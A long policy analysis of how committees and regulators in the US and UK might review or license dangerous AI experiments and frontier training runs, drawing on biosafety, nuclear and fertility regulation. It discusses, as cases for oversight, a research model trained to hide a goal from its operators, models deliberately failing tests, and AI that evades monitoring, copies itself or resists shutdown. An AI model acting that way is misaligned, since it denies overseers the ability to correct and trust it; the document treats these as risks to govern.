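The most detailed design is older than ChatGPT. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposed local committees at research institutions and a federal committee above them. She modelled them mainly on institutional biosafety committees and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Projects would fall into four risk groups according to how badly they could harm people or animals and whether anyone had a remedy. The risk group and the type of study would determine the review:

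| Review | Examples |
|---|---|
| Local and federal committees both review | Projects in the two highest risk groups; deploying a system without a reliable way to correct it or switch it off |
| Both review, and the federal committee advises on containment | Deploying a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network |
| Local committees approve, and the federal committee advises before anyone takes part | Early trials of learning systems with healthy volunteers |
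| The local committee approves | Early tests of learning systems without human or animal contact |
| The researcher notifies the local committee | Taking apart an existing system in a laboratory to see how it works |
| None | Classroom demonstrations off the network; buying a commercial system to study it |

Local committees would have powers similar to those of existing research committees, so a project that needed their approval could not start without it. Congress would have to authorise the federal committee.

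The risk groups would need rewriting today. Autocorrect is in the second group because it might weaken people's ability to write correctly, so a team improving a phone keyboard could need approval before starting. The groups don't list training a model to deceive people. A researcher might argue that fine-tuning a downloaded model is exempt, since it resembles buying a commercial system to study.

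Institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in research, are poorly suited to reviewing dangerous experiments because, under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. *Ethics and society review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes a separate panel that Stanford University set up to fill that gap. Researchers write down the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a faculty panel discusses the statement with them. Participating grant programmes withhold the money until this process is finished. In a trial with an AI grant programme, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced their project's design, though the sample was small. The panel can only hold up grants from participating programmes, so a researcher with other funding can ignore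 it.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, adapt the seven categories of worrying research that NSABB, the federal biosecurity advisory board, set out in 2007. For example, the category for helping a pathogen resist treatment or evade detection becomes a concern about models whose behaviour people cannot predict or detect. They conclude that research on language models as a whole qualifies as worrying, which is too broad to help a committee choose between two experiments. They do not propose a similar board or name any other reviewer, and they say that the label does not by itself require rigid regulation. Under their proposal, independent testers would examine models and developers would publish the results, but nobody could block an experiment.

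Another approach is to control a model's training data. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, recommended banning the training of models on the most dangerous dual-use research, with limits on its use in specialised models. These rules would bind developers without a committee, but an official would still have to decide which research was too dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a related proposal to grade biological datasets by how easily someone could misuse them with AI.

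Some recent papers discuss AI systems that run laboratory experiments themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends dual-use review by institutions, limits on what an AI system can buy or synthesise on its own, and human authorisation for high-risk experiments. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* would set conditions under which automated laboratories must stop for review. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests reducing the review workload with automated checks for low-risk studies that follow a template.

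These safeguards are mainly for biology and chemistry. AI agents that do AI research are harder to supervise in this way, because they may try hundreds of small changes to a model in a day. If a person had to authorise each one, the work would almost stop. A committee could instead approve a programme with fixed limits, such as a maximum amount of computation, no internet access and no changes to the monitoring software. The developer would need new approval to exceed these limits. The bill from Sanders and Casar, and the one Khanna has announced, would ban some of this research.

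### One experiment before two committees

Suppose a university team wants to train a model that hides a goal from its operators, to test whether auditors can discover the goal. Under Jordan's procedure, the team would first send the local committee a form describing the model, the expected risks and benefits, the work's location, network access, cybersecurity, links to industry and publication plans. The team would also declare whether anyone could misuse the results.

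The local committee would then choose a risk group, but the choice could depend on where the model runs. On a sealed computer with no outside users, the model could mislead only the team, which suggests a low group. If someone copied it into a product, it could interfere significantly with users' decisions, which would put it in the third group. Biologists avoid this problem by grading the microbe before they choose its containment. An AI committee should likewise grade the model as if it had already left the sealed computer.

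Before sending the plan to the federal committee, the local committee could ask three questions adapted from animal research, where scientists have to replace, reduce and refine their use of animals. Could the team use a deceptive model that another laboratory has already trained? Would a smaller model be enough for the experiment? Could the hidden goal be harmless, such as mentioning a particular fruit, instead of sabotage? The team might agree to use a small model with a harmless goal, keep it off the internet and delete the weights afterwards.

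The federal committee would see plans from many institutions, so it could better judge whether the experiment was likely to teach anyone something new. It could also consider whether publishing the training method would help someone build a deceptive model for real use. It might advise the team to publish the auditors' results but share the training data only with other approved laboratories.

It is unclear whether the team would have to follow this advice. Jordan lists projects from the third risk group at more than one level of review, and at some of those levels the federal committee only advises. A law based on her design would need to specify whether the advice is binding. Even if it were not, the local committee could make following it a condition of approval.

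Approval would also need a rule for unexpected results. If the model began to hide things unrelated to its trained goal, the team should stop and tell both committees, as biologists must under the 2026 federal policy when work turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The team should also have to submit a new application to move to a much larger model.

Training the small model might take an afternoon, while review by the two committees could take months. Most teams would accept that delay for a frontier model, but not for one that a student could train at home. The federal committee should therefore review only unusual cases, such as those involving a new kind of harmful trait, a frontier model or a system with network access.

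### How much the AI proposals borrow from biology

Proposals to license large training runs draw much less on biology. Belfield mentions high-risk biological experiments only in passing. His main model is nuclear regulation, because frontier training, like nuclear technology, needs expensive, visible facilities and equipment that few companies make. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) cite aviation, medicines and nuclear licensing, and treat nuclear secrecy law as a precedent for classifying AI research. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that funders could require evaluations, limits on capability and audit logs "comparable to those used in biosafety frameworks", but it does not use a particular biosafety body as a model.

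| Proposal | How it uses biology | What it borrows or cites |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Copies mechanisms | Local and national committees, risk groups and levels of review |
| Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Copies a mechanism | NSABB's seven categories |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Passing comparison | Registration of pathogen laboratories, alongside certificates for experimental aircraft |
| Belfield | Passing comparison | Approval of high-risk experiments, in a plan based mainly on nuclear regulation |
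| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Passing comparison | Gain-of-function research on viruses |
| *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* | Passing comparison | Biosafety evaluations, limits and logs |
| *Certified Safe* | Main model is elsewhere | Aviation, with some lessons from medicines |
| Mark and Scher | Main models are elsewhere | Aviation, medicines and nuclear power |
| Stein and Dunlop | Main model is elsewhere | Medicines |
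| Lenhart and Myers West | Main model is elsewhere | Medicines |

Only two of these ten texts copy a biosafety mechanism, and both are about research in general. This makes sense because a frontier training run resembles a reactor in its cost and visibility, while fine-tuning a small model is closer to an experiment with a microbe. The record of biosafety committees is therefore better evidence of how reviewing experiments might work than of how licensing large runs would.

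### Where the comparison fails

Biology does support the basic case for formal review. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) points out that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises alone to protect human research subjects or to keep live Ebola virus safe. In the satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) retells the AI companies' containment failures as leaks of engineered viruses and asks why no outsider steps in. She overstates her field's safeguards when she writes that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks", since some privately funded work needs no federal approval. But an American laboratory must register with the government before it holds Ebola virus, while AI developers have no similar duty before they train a model to attack computers.

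The first difference is funding. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that their framework would lack "teeth" with AI developers that do not need government grants. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* finds the same gap in privately funded biology. GovAI suggests that insurers and investors should consider biosafety standards when they back AI-enabled biology. They could do the same for dangerous AI experiments, and the largest developers need investors. But investors might worry more about a rival getting ahead than about a badly contained experiment.

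A statute would be more reliable, and it could cover experiments that never lead to a release. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice analysis, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors".

AI experiments are also much easier to repeat. A biologist whose committee refused an experiment with a dangerous virus would still need the virus, a secure laboratory and trained staff to do it elsewhere, whereas an AI researcher could download an open model and rent a computer. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite Alpaca, a language model that a Stanford team made in 2023 for less than $600. Refusing a cheap experiment would stop an honest team but hardly anyone else. Review is more useful for experiments on unreleased frontier models, because only the developer and those it gives access to can run them.

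There is no agreed list of dangerous AI experiments, although China's ethics rules list a few kinds of AI research for extra review. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) criticised the US government for giving no guidance on which national security risks AI evaluations should prioritise. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks whether any experiment more complex than a simple grid-based game should be suspect. Another, *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, suggests that a model's ability to copy itself might correspond to a microbe's ability to spread. Biologists have not settled their own list either. RAND has proposed criteria that it hopes will help both expert and AI reviewers.

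A first AI list could be short. It might cover training a model to evade monitoring, copy itself to other computers, resist shutdown or help with weapons of mass destruction. It might exempt models too weak to do any of these things outside the laboratory. Such a list would not have included Betley's coding experiment, so the rules would also need to require researchers to report harmful traits they produced unintentionally.

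## Who would sit on the body and who would pay

Most people who know enough to review a frontier training run work for the companies that would apply, own shares in them or could earn far more by joining them. A review body would therefore have to hire experts without letting their former or future employers influence its decisions. The American proposals give more detail on where in government the body would sit than on how it would prevent that influence.

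### A home in government

The 2024 framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King listed four possible homes, with a short argument for each:

- A council of existing agencies could draw on expertise from across the government. The senators' model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies.
- The Commerce Department already has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the bureau that runs export controls.
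- The Energy Department has supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience with classified information.
- A new agency could hire people specifically for this work.

When the senators turned the framework into a bill, S. 5616, they chose an office in Commerce but kept part of the council. The bill names eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, that would each have to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. This is a sensible compromise, because a council whose members all have other jobs can easily delay a difficult case. But an agency may not lend its best employee, and someone who leaves after a year will have seen only a few models.

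Hawley and Blumenthal put their testing programme in the Department of Energy, where *Certified Safe* would also place its licensing agency. That choice could create a conflict of interest like the one in early nuclear regulation. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics argued that promoting the industry weakened the commission's regulation of it, and in 1974 Congress split the commission and gave licensing to a separate regulator. The Department of Energy's laboratories now use leading companies' AI models in their research, so the department would be reviewing its suppliers. The Department of Commerce has a similar conflict because it also promotes American business.

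A new agency would, in principle, avoid this conflict. In 2023, the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, told a House committee that the country might need a new body "to license AI software". Gladstone AI and the Center for AI Policy each proposed a single licensing agency called the Frontier AI Systems Administration, or a close variant. Gladstone also wanted an interagency task force to coordinate safeguards until Congress created the agency.

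Sanders and Casar go further and propose a cabinet department. Their argument is more about power than administration. In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders said that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. A cabinet secretary would have more standing than an under secretary in a dispute with those companies or with the Pentagon. But the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time, so the department would be independent of the industry only if the president were also independent of it.

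Another bill, H.R. 9323, would also create a department, according to AIP's legislative record, *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The only action the record lists is the bill's introduction in the House on 15 June 2026. The department's name doesn't show whether it would fund AI or review it.

The opposing view is that existing regulators should handle AI within their own fields. According to the trade publication Forkast, the G20 countries endorsed principles in September 2026 that advise against creating AI-specific regulators. Relying on existing regulators works well for a model that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator already exists, but less well for a general-purpose training run, which has no particular use yet and so falls under no existing regulator.

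Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework calls for an "independent oversight body" without explaining what would make it independent. The United States usually does this with a commission of several members from both parties, who serve fixed terms and can be removed by the president only for good cause. That protection has become much less reliable. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Democratic members of several commissions without good cause, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued.

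A self-regulatory body like the one the AI companies have suggested would face less pressure from the White House but more from its own members. FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator the companies cite, gets its money from the firms it oversees, but its rules require more public governors than industry governors on its board, and an AI body would need at least that safeguard.

### Appointments, pay and conflict rules

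| Proposal | Who chooses the people | Required expertise | Staff and money | Ties to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Strong conflict of interest rules" for personnel |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | The governor names five board members, whom the state senate confirms; legislative leaders name four | Seats for weapons, AI safety, cybersecurity and academic AI experts | Nine members; an earlier version allowed fees | One seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community |
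| S. 5616 (lapsed January 2025) | The president names an Under Secretary, whom the Senate confirms; no fixed term | National security for the head; AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics among the staff | Up to 50 staff outside normal civil service rules; $50 million; no fees | No rule |
| S. 5061 (introduced July 2026) | Five officials each name at least one board member, and the Commerce Secretary adds outside experts; up to two terms of up to three years | Technical and testing expertise among the outside members | The section that creates the board sets no number of members, pay, budget or fees | Industry experts may serve, with disclosure, recusal and removal |
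| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (sponsors' summary) | Not stated | Experts on AI for the advisory board | Not stated | The board's advice is to be "independent" |

S. 5616 is the most practical of these proposals about hiring. Ordinary federal salaries stop at just under $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that. The bill would have let the office set its own pay for up to 50 people and hire them without the usual procedures. The same clause would also have let the Under Secretary dismiss them without the usual protections, so an expert who wanted to refuse a popular model would have had less job security than the office's clerical staff.

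The Under Secretary heading the office would have needed experience in national security but not in AI. That background suits decisions about weapons, the bill's main concern. The Under Secretary would have had to rely on the staff in technical disputes, such as whether a model had deliberately failed a test.

California's SB 1047 would have given large developers safety duties and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's rules on compute thresholds and audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The governor would have chosen only five of the members, which was a good idea because a company that had won over the governor would still have faced four members chosen by others. Reserving a seat for the industry is harder to defend. The industry member could not have decided anything alone, but would have heard every discussion of rules that applied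 to an employer or its competitors. California law already bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their finances. Applied strictly, that law could have kept the industry member out of much of the board's work.

An earlier version of SB 1047 would also have created a Frontier Model Division, funded partly by developer fees, to do the daily work. Amendments in August 2024 removed the division and left most of the work to an existing state agency.

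### The AI Risk Board

Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has the most detailed rules on membership, though its AI Risk Board would have no authority over individual models. The board would be part of NIST and would develop the tests for frontier models and recommend good practice to developers.

The heads of NIST, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would then add people from outside government, including leading technical experts with and without ties to AI companies. Members would need a top secret clearance and would lose their seats if they could not get one.

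Every member would have to publicly disclose relevant financial and employment relationships. Members could not join a discussion or vote from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit", and the board would have to remove anyone who broke the conflict-of-interest policy. These rules are much better than none, but they have three weaknesses.

The bill doesn't limit how many members can come from industry, so a Commerce Secretary who favoured the companies could appoint ten. The board would also write its own conflict-of-interest policy. When a member left early, the chair would nominate a successor, from the same category if possible, and the other members would vote on the choice, so an industry majority could maintain itself for years.

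The recusal rule suits decisions about one company better than general ones. Suppose the board is deciding how well a model must hack before it counts as a frontier model. A high standard would spare several companies, including some members' employers, the duty to give the government early access. Each of those members could argue that the benefit to their employer was indirect. If the board applied the rule strictly, it would lose all its industry experts for its most important decision. It could let them give evidence in public and leave the vote to the others, but the bill does not require this.

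The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Sanders's office describes the board in the Sanders and Casar bill as an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts who would give the new department "independent scientific and technical advice". It doesn't specify the number of members, their terms or any conflict-of-interest rules. Roll Call reports that the department would use this advice to write its rules for AI development, so the board could influence the length of the pause on training. A researcher on the board with shares in the company that was ahead when the pause began would have a financial interest in how long it lasted.

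### How many reviewers a year's training would need

CAISI, the existing American body, had a few dozen staff at the start of 2026. In 2024 Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute that became CAISI. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year. Neither body issues licences. A proposal to give CAISI $100 million a year would raise its funding slightly above the British institute's.

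Whether that would be enough for licensing depends on how many applications arrive and how long each takes. Nobody has run such a system, so any estimate rests on guesses, but it is possible to state them. Suppose six companies each start two pre-training runs and four large reinforcement learning runs a year, and each releases two models. Suppose also that each review takes the people and time shown here:

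| Review | Number a year | People | Weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | 12 | 8 | 12 | 1,152 |
| Before a large reinforcement learning run | 24 | 5 | 4 | 480 |
| Before release | 12 | 10 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Total | 48 | | | 2,832 |

If each reviewer spends 40 weeks a year on reviews, the body needs about 71 reviewers. If it also needs one person for every two reviewers to build tests, run computers and handle appeals, the total staff is about 106. At $350,000 each for pay, benefits and office costs, the staff would cost about $37 million a year. Computing and secure rooms would add $25 million, for a total annual budget of about $62 million.

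The estimate depends most on what counts as a new run. If companies started three times as many large reinforcement learning runs, the body would need about 95 reviewers and $75 million. Duties during training, such as keeping inspectors at a company's data centre, would add to that. The estimate also assumes a threshold at or near 10^26. At 10^25, the body would have many more applicants.

Staffing for the average workload would also leave the body short of reviewers in its busiest months. If all six companies sought a pre-training review and a release review in the same quarter, the body would need 108 reviewers at once. With only 71, it would have to miss deadlines, rush the work or let companies do part of it themselves. Aviation regulators have long taken the last option, authorising manufacturers' employees to carry out some certification work. An AI body that did the same would again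 be relying on employees of the companies it was supposed to check.

By this estimate, CAISI could not run a licensing system on $10 million, which would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing. The $50 million in S. 5616 was a single sum with no stated period, and would have lasted less than ten months. The bill also only authorised the money, so Congress would still have had to provide it separately. A budget of $100 million a year would cover the work, with some room for busy periods, if the body could hire enough people.

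### Taxes or fees

None of the federal texts in the table sets a fee, so taxpayers would presumably pay. Taxpayer funding would keep the reviewer from depending on the companies' money, but Congress would control its budget, and the companies could lobby for a smaller one.

Other regulators charge the firms they review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from licence holders and applicants. The Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review an application for a new drug that includes clinical data. At $62 million for 48 reviews, an AI body would need about $1.3 million per review, or roughly $10 million a year from each of the six companies. A company that counts as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act averages at least $3.3 billion a year in AI spending, so the fees would be at most about 0.3% of that. Small applicants would need a discount.

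The drug fees also show how paying for review can give an industry influence over it. Congress introduced them in 1992 in return for faster reviews, and has to renew them every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with drug companies over the fees and its own performance goals. Critics argue that this encourages the agency to treat the companies as customers. Supporters answer that the money ended long delays, which also harmed patients. An AI law could avoid these negotiations by setting a permanent fee formula based on the body's actual costs. The body should receive the same amount whether it approves or refuses an application.

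### What conflict rules leave out

Blumenthal and Hawley were right to mention the "revolving door", in which officials leave for jobs at the companies they regulated. The text from Sen. Blumenthal's office has one sentence on the subject and leaves the rules to Congress. General federal law already forbids officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, and limits when former officials can represent a company before their old agency. A reviewer could still assess a company's application while hoping for a job there.

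Barring reviewers from working for any frontier developer for two years after they leave would reduce the temptation but also deter good candidates. The body could offset this at a modest cost by paying them part of their salary during those two years. With 71 reviewers and a fifth leaving each year, about 28 people would be receiving these payments at any time. At $150,000 each, the payments would total about $4 million a year.

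Banning people who have worked in the industry would be a mistake. A reviewer who has trained large models is much more likely to notice what an application leaves out. Two leading figures at the UK institute, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI, and Irving had also worked at Google DeepMind. The body could reasonably require new staff to sell their shares, including those in private companies, and to stay away from their former employer's applications for a few years. But with only about six applicants, a body that hired heavily from two of them could run short of people to review those two.

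Critics of regulation worry more about shared assumptions than about bribery or job offers. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulation. The experts most often described agenda-setting, advocacy, influence over academic research and control of information. Disclosure forms do little to limit these. A reviewer who owns no shares in AI companies and has never worked for one may still have learned to test models from the companies' papers, and may have to use their data to judge what result is normal.

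More rules about personnel would not solve this. The body would need its own computers and tests, and enough staff to repeat a company's experiments instead of reading about them. It could also adopt dissent reports like OpenAI's and publish one with each decision, so outsiders could see which objections the reviewers had overruled.

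## Proposed licensing authorities in the United Kingdom

No British authority issues licences to train or release a frontier model. In opposition, the Labour Party suggested licensing AI developers, but it has not introduced a bill to do so since taking office in July 2024. Peers, MPs and campaigners have proposed their own schemes. One of the two main bills would coordinate existing regulators and the other would ban superintelligence, but neither includes a licence.

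### Labour's promises

In June 2023 Lucy Powell, then Labour's shadow culture secretary, suggested that developers should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. A body at arm's length from ministers could issue the licences, as regulators do for medicines and nuclear power, according to The Spectator Australia's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023). Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* quotes her concern about "the lack of any regulation of the large language models", including how companies build them.

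Of Powell's two examples, nuclear power is the closer match for a licence that developers need before they start work. She made the suggestion in a newspaper interview and did not specify the licensing threshold, the authority's membership or the grounds for refusing a licence.

By November Labour was proposing a weaker measure, a duty to notify with no power to refuse. It promised to make firms report before training models above a capability threshold and carry out safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023).

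Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, a phrase that could cover anything from incident reporting to licensing. In government, Labour also promised to make the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, a statutory body, according to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI. Neither promise had led to a frontier AI bill by early December 2026. A transcript published by UK Parliament records a witness complaining to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation on AI legislation was running late and that ministers wanted it to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

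When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the institute's work, according to the Lords record. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a ban but were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

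On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the duty to report might apply only to operators of essential services affected by an incident, not to AI companies.

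On 30 November, Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, called for international agreement that people must be able to control AI, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the cyber bill, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He did not announce a licence or a frontier AI bill.

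### One AI regulator or thirteen

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed an AI Authority in a bill he first introduced in November 2023. The authority would coordinate other regulators but not license developers. The first two functions listed in AGORA's text of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024*, are to ensure that existing regulators take account of AI and that their approaches are consistent. The authority would also look for gaps in regulators' powers and accredit independent auditors.

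One clause of the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* applies to training. It would require "any person involved in training AI" to give the authority a record of all third-party data and intellectual property they had used, and to assure it that they had informed consent. There is no compute threshold, so a student who trained a small image classifier would have to provide the same kind of record as OpenAI. The clause deals with copyright more than safety, and it gives the authority no power to stop a training run.

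Ministers would settle the authority's membership in regulations. Holmes assured peers that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator".

The first bill fell with the 2024 election. Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025, but Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) records no later stage. Private members' bills don't carry over between parliamentary sessions, so this one lapsed when a new session began in 2026. Holmes was still asking for an AI bill in a debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Harper, another Conservative, said in the same debate that existing regulators should adopt common principles, and opposed a single AI regulator.

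Britain has at least 13 regulators whose remits include AI. Several of them told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that new powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. On 14 September the committee, which has members from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

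A single regulator could issue training licences if Parliament gave it that power. But UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* describes a committee inquiry into what rules would protect human rights when people develop and use AI. A regulator built to protect those rights would need experts on privacy and discrimination, few of whom could tell whether a sandbox would contain a new model.

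### Approval before sale and a national laboratory

Stein and Dunlop's paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *Safe before sale*, is the British think-tank proposal closest to a licence. They argued that the riskiest models should need approval both during development and before release. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe, regulators would examine the evidence themselves, and compulsory industry fees would help fund the work. The paper gives principles for a regulator, so a government that adopted them would still have to decide how safe a model must be to gain approval.

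In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, proposed starting with a research laboratory called Sentinel, which would study and test safe AI and might later provide the expertise for an international regulator. The government set up its own testing institute that November, but Britain still has no regulator to act on the results.

### What the AI Security Institute can require

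The AI Security Institute, directed by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, is a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model, delay a training run or block a release.

The weakness of voluntary access became clear in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that by 12 October the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's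 Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access.

A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. That would give developers a reason to cooperate, but it would not cover a model that an American company used only in the United States. The developer could also face conflicting requirements if the US government had told it to share nothing.

Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reports that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory footing for the AI Security Institute. Companies might be more guarded with the institute if it became a regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as carefully balancing its work on foreign companies' models with the growing calls for regulation. A separate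 licensing body could protect the institute's relationship with companies, but the institute's test results would probably be the main evidence against an applicant, so companies would still have a reason to be careful.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in existing powers, including the lack of statutory access to models, controls on training and internal use, enforceable containment, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop. Select committees can only make recommendations, and the government normally has two months to reply.

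Eleven days after that report, the institute warned Burnham in a letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". It had found no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute can only pass on such doubts, whereas a licensing official who had them about an application could refuse it.

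### ControlAI's bill

A ControlAI briefing proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator under the science department, with power to license developers whose models exceeded certain compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks". The group's later bill does not include licensing or establish a board or regulator.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed one could face up to life in prison. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

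The bill also tries to stop developers from getting close. It controls three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources**, starting with computing power. The Home Secretary could designate large suppliers, who would have to record their customers, the amount each one used and, where known, the purpose.
- **Skills**, meaning a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to filter training data and avoid rewarding these skills.
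- **Accelerants**, starting with automated AI research. Intentionally pursuing one would carry the same penalties as building superintelligence.

The Home Secretary could enforce these rules in several ways:

| Power | When the Home Secretary could use it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | To check compliance by those with monitoring duties, or on reasonable suspicion of a serious offence | At a reasonable time, and not in private homes |
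| Suspension notice | On reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | The notice sets its own length, with no maximum |
| Emergency direction | When a precursor skill is reaching a level that threatens national security, even if nobody has broken the law | Six months, renewable after a review and a statement to Parliament |

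The inspection power is unusually good. Inspectors could test a model without the developer watching and forbid the developer to keep details of the test, so it could not train its next model to pass the same test. The suspension notice needs more work, because it could stop a training run for years and the bill provides no hearing or appeal. A developer would have to ask a court for judicial review.

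The ban is very broad because any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. On a plain reading, a security company could commit a crime by training a model to find and exploit flaws in its clients' systems without supervision. The bill explicitly rules out a defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. Its prohibitions also bind the Crown, so government testers might have to stop measuring models' hacking ability by fine-tuning them. A licensing authority could have allowed this work under conditions.

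ControlAI's draft contains at least one mistake. The provision setting the fine for ignoring the required precautions cites a subsection about reviewing a government assessment instead of the offence two subsections later.

A training run that took place wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence under the bill, but a run would count as British if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational work was done in the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a run its staff designed there could be covered even if the computers were in America.

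The bill is very unlikely to pass. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills rarely become law, and the government declined to support this one. Over 125 lawmakers back ControlAI's campaign to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026), but they may not all support the bill. An earlier version of the group's statement, quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), asked for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which someone could sign while preferring a licence to a ban.

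### The fertility regulator

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority already licenses embryo research one project at a time. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the authority. Unlike most American biosafety review, the rule applies whoever pays for the research.

A research licence covers one project for up to three years. The authority must be satisfied that the project needs human embryos and serves a purpose listed in the law, such as increasing knowledge about serious disease. It can inspect the laboratory and revoke the licence. The authority cannot waive limits set by Parliament, such as the ban on keeping an embryo beyond 14 days. Breaking that rule can lead to ten years in prison.

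The law keeps scientists and doctors from controlling the authority. The chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors or embryo researchers. Doctors, embryo researchers and people who fund such research must make up at least a third but less than half of the other members. An AI board could use the same rule to get expert advice without giving the industry a majority. Fees from licensed clinics pay for most of the authority's work.

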